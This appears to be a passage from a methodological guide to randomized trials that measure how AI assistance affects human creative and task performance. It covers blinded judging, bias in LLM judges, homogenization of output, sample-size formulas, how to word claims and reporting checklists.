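*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing identifying data from the work, shuffling the pieces, and using judges who have no other role in the study. The judges should practise together first and reach a minimum level of agreement, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the pieces rather than disagreement between judges. High agreement doesn't prove that the blinding worked, because judges who all dislike AI prose will also agree with each other.

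A better check is to ask the judges to guess which work had AI help. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had readers rate short stories and then estimate how likely it was that AI had written each one, before telling them whether the writer had had access to AI. Asking for guesses after all the ratings are in is safest, since judges who expect the question may start looking for AI. The blinding probably worked if they guess no better than chance. Accurate guesses may mean that prejudice affected the scores, but the judges may also have just assumed that the best work had AI help.

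LLM judges cost less than human ones, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites evidence that they recognise text from their own model family and score it higher. This bias is hard to avoid with a co-creation arm, because its members may use every major model. It doesn't raise the unaided arm's scores, so it inflates the measured effect of LLM access. Researchers can measure the bias by having people also score a random sample from each arm. If the LLM scores the unaided arm 2 points higher than people do, and the co-creation arm 6 points higher, then 4 points of the measured difference between the arms come from the judge.

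### Rewriting everything in one style

Removing names from entries doesn't remove an LLM's style, so Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, had an LLM rewrite every entry before anyone judged it. They compared human teams with teams of LLM agents that discussed each problem among themselves. The six problems ranged from plastic waste to an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". The 114 human teams of three or six people had up to 12 minutes per problem and produced 341 valid ideas, while the LLM teams produced 4,541. No team combined people and AI, so the study compares A with U.

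GPT-4.1 paraphrased every idea in under 100 plain words, in the third person, without jargon, brand names or traces of the brainstorming. Five trained judges then rated the mixed ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing where each came from. Their intraclass correlations averaged 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness. Hu and colleagues rescaled both ratings to 0–1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score.

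| Average rating | Human teams | LLM teams | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.309 | 0.532 | 1.29 |
| Usefulness | 0.569 | 0.583 | 0.08 |
| Creativity | 0.151 | 0.297 | 1.50 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 1.50 means that a random LLM idea scores higher than a random human idea about 86% of the time. The rewriting makes it much less likely that length, vocabulary or a confident tone explains the difference.

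Paraphrasing with GPT-4.1 could introduce its own distortions, however. A paraphrase can clarify a muddled human idea, which would help the human teams, or drop the detail that made the idea work, which would hurt them. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models being tested, and it may paraphrase ideas like its own more faithfully. This doesn't seem to have given it an advantage over other models, since teams using OpenAI's o3 generally scored higher than teams using GPT-4.1. But the paraphrasing could still have favoured LLM ideas in general.

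The mix of ideas probably didn't help the LLMs' novelty scores. Judges rated each idea's novelty relative to the others, and about 93% of those came from LLMs. If the LLM ideas were much alike, the human ones should have stood out.

Rewriting has another drawback in a co-creation study, because better wording is part of what people get from AI. If the task is to write a persuasive grant application, rewriting removes a real benefit. One solution is to give the originals to one group of judges and the rewritten versions to another. If open access adds 12 points on the originals and 9 on the rewritten texts, about 3 points come from wording or from distortions introduced by the rewriting. Someone should also compare a sample of the rewritten texts with the originals to find content that the LLM added or lost.

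### Scoring the whole group

Even fair scores for individual pieces can miss a loss of variety, because each piece can improve while the set becomes more alike. Doshi and Hauser demonstrated this in a study that asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked without AI, one could request a single story idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Among those with access, 88% requested at least one.

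A separate group of 600 readers rated the stories. Those by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, and the least creative writers gained the most. Usefulness here meant how suitable the story was for its readers and for publication as a book.

Ratings of single stories can't show how similar the stories are to each other. To measure this, Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how close it was to the average of the others in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the group without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases amount to 11% and 9% of that range.

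Later studies mostly found similar results. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets and found that LLM-generated ideas were more alike than human ideas in every one, although the difference ranged from 0.38 to more than 5 standard deviations.

When people and AI work together, how varied the results are depends largely on who supplies the ideas. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native speakers of English to invent metaphors. The metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them, but there was no detectable loss of variety when people invented their own and AI only helped to explain them. When the metaphors were measured together with their explanations, however, the texts were more alike in both AI groups than in the group without AI, which suggests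 that AI help with the explanations made the wording more uniform even when the ideas stayed varied.

Researchers therefore have to decide whether they care about varied ideas or varied texts. They should also measure diversity on the original work, not on versions an LLM has rewritten for blind judging, because the rewriting could make the texts more alike.

The loss also depends on how many people use AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define diversity as the average difference between two randomly chosen pieces of work. If a share x of the group uses AI, both pieces come from AI users with probability x², neither does with probability (1 − x)², and exactly one does with probability 2x(1 − x). The diversity of the group is therefore

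D(x) = (1 − x)² × D₀ + x² × D₁ + 2x(1 − x) × D₀₁,

where D₀ is the average difference between two pieces made without AI, D₁ between two made with AI, and D₀₁ between one of each.

Suppose these are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.58. Diversity is then 0.52 if 60% of people use AI and 0.40 if everyone does, losses of 0.08 and 0.20 compared with nobody using it. Average quality changes in proportion to the share of people using AI, so 60% use brings 60% of the full gain in quality but only about 40% of the full loss of diversity. A co-creation arm in which many people ignore AI can therefore make the trade-off look better than it will be once everyone uses it.

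Nguyen and colleagues tested this with scientific hypotheses and very short stories, using a model from Qwen. Copying the AI's answer unchanged gave the largest gain in quality and the largest loss of diversity. Diversity fell less when the person and the AI both contributed, though it stayed below that of people working alone. More back-and-forth with the AI and a wider mix of models and personas also reduced the loss. This suggests that a co-creation arm, whose members choose different tools, might lose less diversity than a fixed-system arm. But the difference could be small, because earlier research cited by Nguyen and colleagues found that different models also produce similar creative work.

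Each arm has only one diversity score, which makes it harder to judge whether a difference between arms is due to chance. An arm of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, but the pairs overlap, so they aren't independent measurements. A simple test is to shuffle people between the two arms a few thousand times and count how often the shuffled arms differ at least as much as the real ones. Researchers who count distinct ideas instead should compare arms of equal size, since larger groups come up with more ideas.

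None of this matters for a task with one right answer, where everyone's work should be the same. But a firm that asks 100 people for product ideas gains little if they all suggest the same one.

### How many teams a study needs

When people work together and hand in one result, the team is the unit to count. Sixty teams of three produce 60 scores, even though 180 people took part. The number of teams needed in each arm is approximately

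n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations of the team scores. The value of z₁ depends on the significance threshold. It is 1.96 for the usual threshold of 0.05 and 2.81 for the stricter 0.005. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80% power. To detect half a standard deviation at the 0.05 threshold, a study needs 2 × 2.80² / 0.25, or about 63 teams per arm.

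| Effect to detect, in standard deviations | Teams per arm at 0.05 | Teams per arm at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (12 points in the invented study) | 25 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 107 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 167 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |
| 0.27 (4 points in the invented study) | 221 | 375 |

(An ordinary t-test needs one or two more. The point values assume that team scores have a standard deviation of 15, which real researchers would have to estimate from a pilot or an earlier study.)

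*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes the 0.005 threshold for new claims about the effects of AI, because early studies set precedents and false positives are hard to undo. It accepts looser thresholds for direct replications and very large preregistered studies. When earlier studies offer no guide, it suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4. At the 0.005 threshold, detecting an effect of that size requires 167 to 296 teams per arm, or 1,002 to 1,776 participants in a study with two arms and three people per team.

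Few studies could do this, and a strict threshold also misses more real effects. With 63 teams per arm, a true effect of half a standard deviation would reach the 0.05 threshold 80% of the time but the 0.005 threshold only about half the time. In a study of dangerous skills, missing a real effect is the more worrying mistake, so readers should look at the upper end of the interval, whichever threshold the researchers chose.

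If teammates receive individual scores, each person adds less information than someone working alone would. The required number of people therefore grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the correlation between teammates' scores. For teams of three and a correlation of 0.3, the requirement rises from 63 people per arm to 101, or 34 teams.

The same problem arises when one team submits several pieces of work. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the human teams submitted about three ideas each, and the main test treated all 341 ideas as independent. Grouping the ideas by their source barely changed the 95% interval for the difference in creativity (0.134 to 0.157 instead of 0.135 to 0.156). A model that also allowed for variation between the six problems gave a wider interval, 0.086 to 0.179. This was still far from zero, but the interval might have included zero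 if the effect had been a tenth as large.

Some questions need much larger samples. Testing whether beginners gain more from AI than experts, for example, takes about four times as many participants as testing whether AI helps at all. Measuring many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. If AI has no effect on any of five unrelated outcomes, a study that tests each at the 0.05 threshold still has a 23% chance of finding at least one "effect". Researchers should therefore choose one main outcome in advance and register it publicly.

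Many researchers will never recruit 63 teams. With ten teams per arm in the invented study, the interval for the 12-point effect would run from about −2 to 26, too wide to be much help in making a decision. Romero-Severson and colleagues' case for describing how participants work instead is stronger for studies this small.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to state what their sample was large enough to detect. Small studies can still contribute to a later estimate if they publish the average, standard deviation and number of teams for each arm. Six similar studies with ten teams per arm would together come close to 63 teams per arm.

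### Wording the claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for claims. A sound claim names the population and task, the kind of AI access that researchers assigned, the estimated effect with its interval, the outcome, the comparison group and the study period. It ends with the limits beyond which more evidence is necessary. With some invented details, the claim for the running example could read:

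> In one-day sessions in October 2026, 200 adults without training in the task took a 100-point test. Being allowed to use any LLM on the market raised the average score by an estimated 12 points (95% interval 7.8 to 16.2), compared with having web search but no LLM. Extending this result to other tasks, trained users or later models would require further evidence.

An overreaching version would be:

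> AI makes people 24% better at their jobs.

The arithmetic is right, since 12 is 24% of 50. But readers can't tell from "AI" that people chose among the tools available in one particular month, and that 40% of them chose none. "Makes people better" suggests a lasting skill, although nobody tested the participants after taking the tools away. "Their jobs" generalizes from one test to all of their work. The sentence also leaves out the interval and the comparison group.

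The guidelines recommend reporting the effect of use separately. In the invented study, a second sentence could give this effect as an estimated gain of 20 points (13 to 27) for people who used an LLM because they were allowed to.

Comparisons with an AI working alone need different wording, because researchers don't assign people to that condition. If the AI made 100 attempts, its 4-point lead over the co-creation arm would have a 95% interval from −0.2 to 8.2. Researchers could fairly write "This system averaged 66 points, 4 more than people who could use any LLM, but the difference could be due to chance", but not "AI now beats people who use AI".

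Hu and colleagues' title is also broader than their experiment. The details would make a poor title, but they belong in the abstract. On six short problems, ideas from teams of GPT-4.1, o3 and other models scored 0.146 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than ideas from human teams, which had 12 minutes per problem. GPT-4.1 had rewritten all the ideas before they were scored. Just over half of the human participants were students.

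### What to report

Readers can check such claims only if they know how researchers obtained the human score, and often they don't. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 benchmarks for models that process images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developer reports from spring 2025 with the criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* and found noticeable shortfalls.

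*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a disclosure standard that draws heavily on a 2025 position paper on human baselines by Wei and colleagues. Most of the points it takes from that paper concern how to design a good baseline rather than what to disclose.

| Subject | What STREAM asks developers to disclose | What STREAM takes from Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Their number, qualifications and recruitment | Calculate the sample size in advance, avoid biased recruitment, and define terms such as "expert" |
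| Scores | A summary score, its uncertainty, and any differences between the human and AI tests | Use comparable statistics for people and AI, and acknowledge any shortening of the test for people |
| Conditions | Time allowed, resources, incentives and time spent | Give people enough time, suitable tools and good incentives |

The main criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* apply to benchmarks, but the paper also gives provisional advice for uplift studies, such as reporting participants' experience with AI, the training and models they received, and the steps taken against contamination.

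Researchers could meet the minimum requirement on resources by saying that the co-creation arm had "internet access and any AI tool", but this would omit most of what readers need to know. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a more detailed checklist, VERSIO-AI, for claims about what AI models can do. It covers the exact model version, the date, the access tier, the reasoning setting, the tools and the scaffolding. These details are usually fixed within an AI-only condition but may differ for every participant in a co-creation arm, so researchers have to report how many people used each model, setting and tool.

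The checklist below is for co-creation arms, with made-up entries for the invented study.

| Item | What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tool rule | The exact instructions to each arm | Any LLM on sale to the public, including agents, as much or as little as you like; the other arm may use web search but no LLM |
| Dates | When people did the task, and any important model releases during that time | October 5 to 30, 2026; one new model on October 19 |
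| Models used | Each model and version, the subscription and reasoning setting, and how many people used it | Model P: 35 people; model Q: 20; others: 15; some people used more than one |
| Spending | Who paid, the limit, and the typical and highest amounts | The study paid up to $50 per person; median $4, highest $38 |
| Share using AI | The percentage of the co-creation arm that used AI at all, and the source of that figure | 60%, from a question after the task and exported chats |
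| Contamination | The percentage of the unaided arm that used AI, and how researchers checked | None in 30 randomly chosen screen recordings, so probably below 10% |
| Selection of scores | Average or best result, number of attempts, and anyone left out | Average of all 100 people in each arm, one attempt each, nobody left out |
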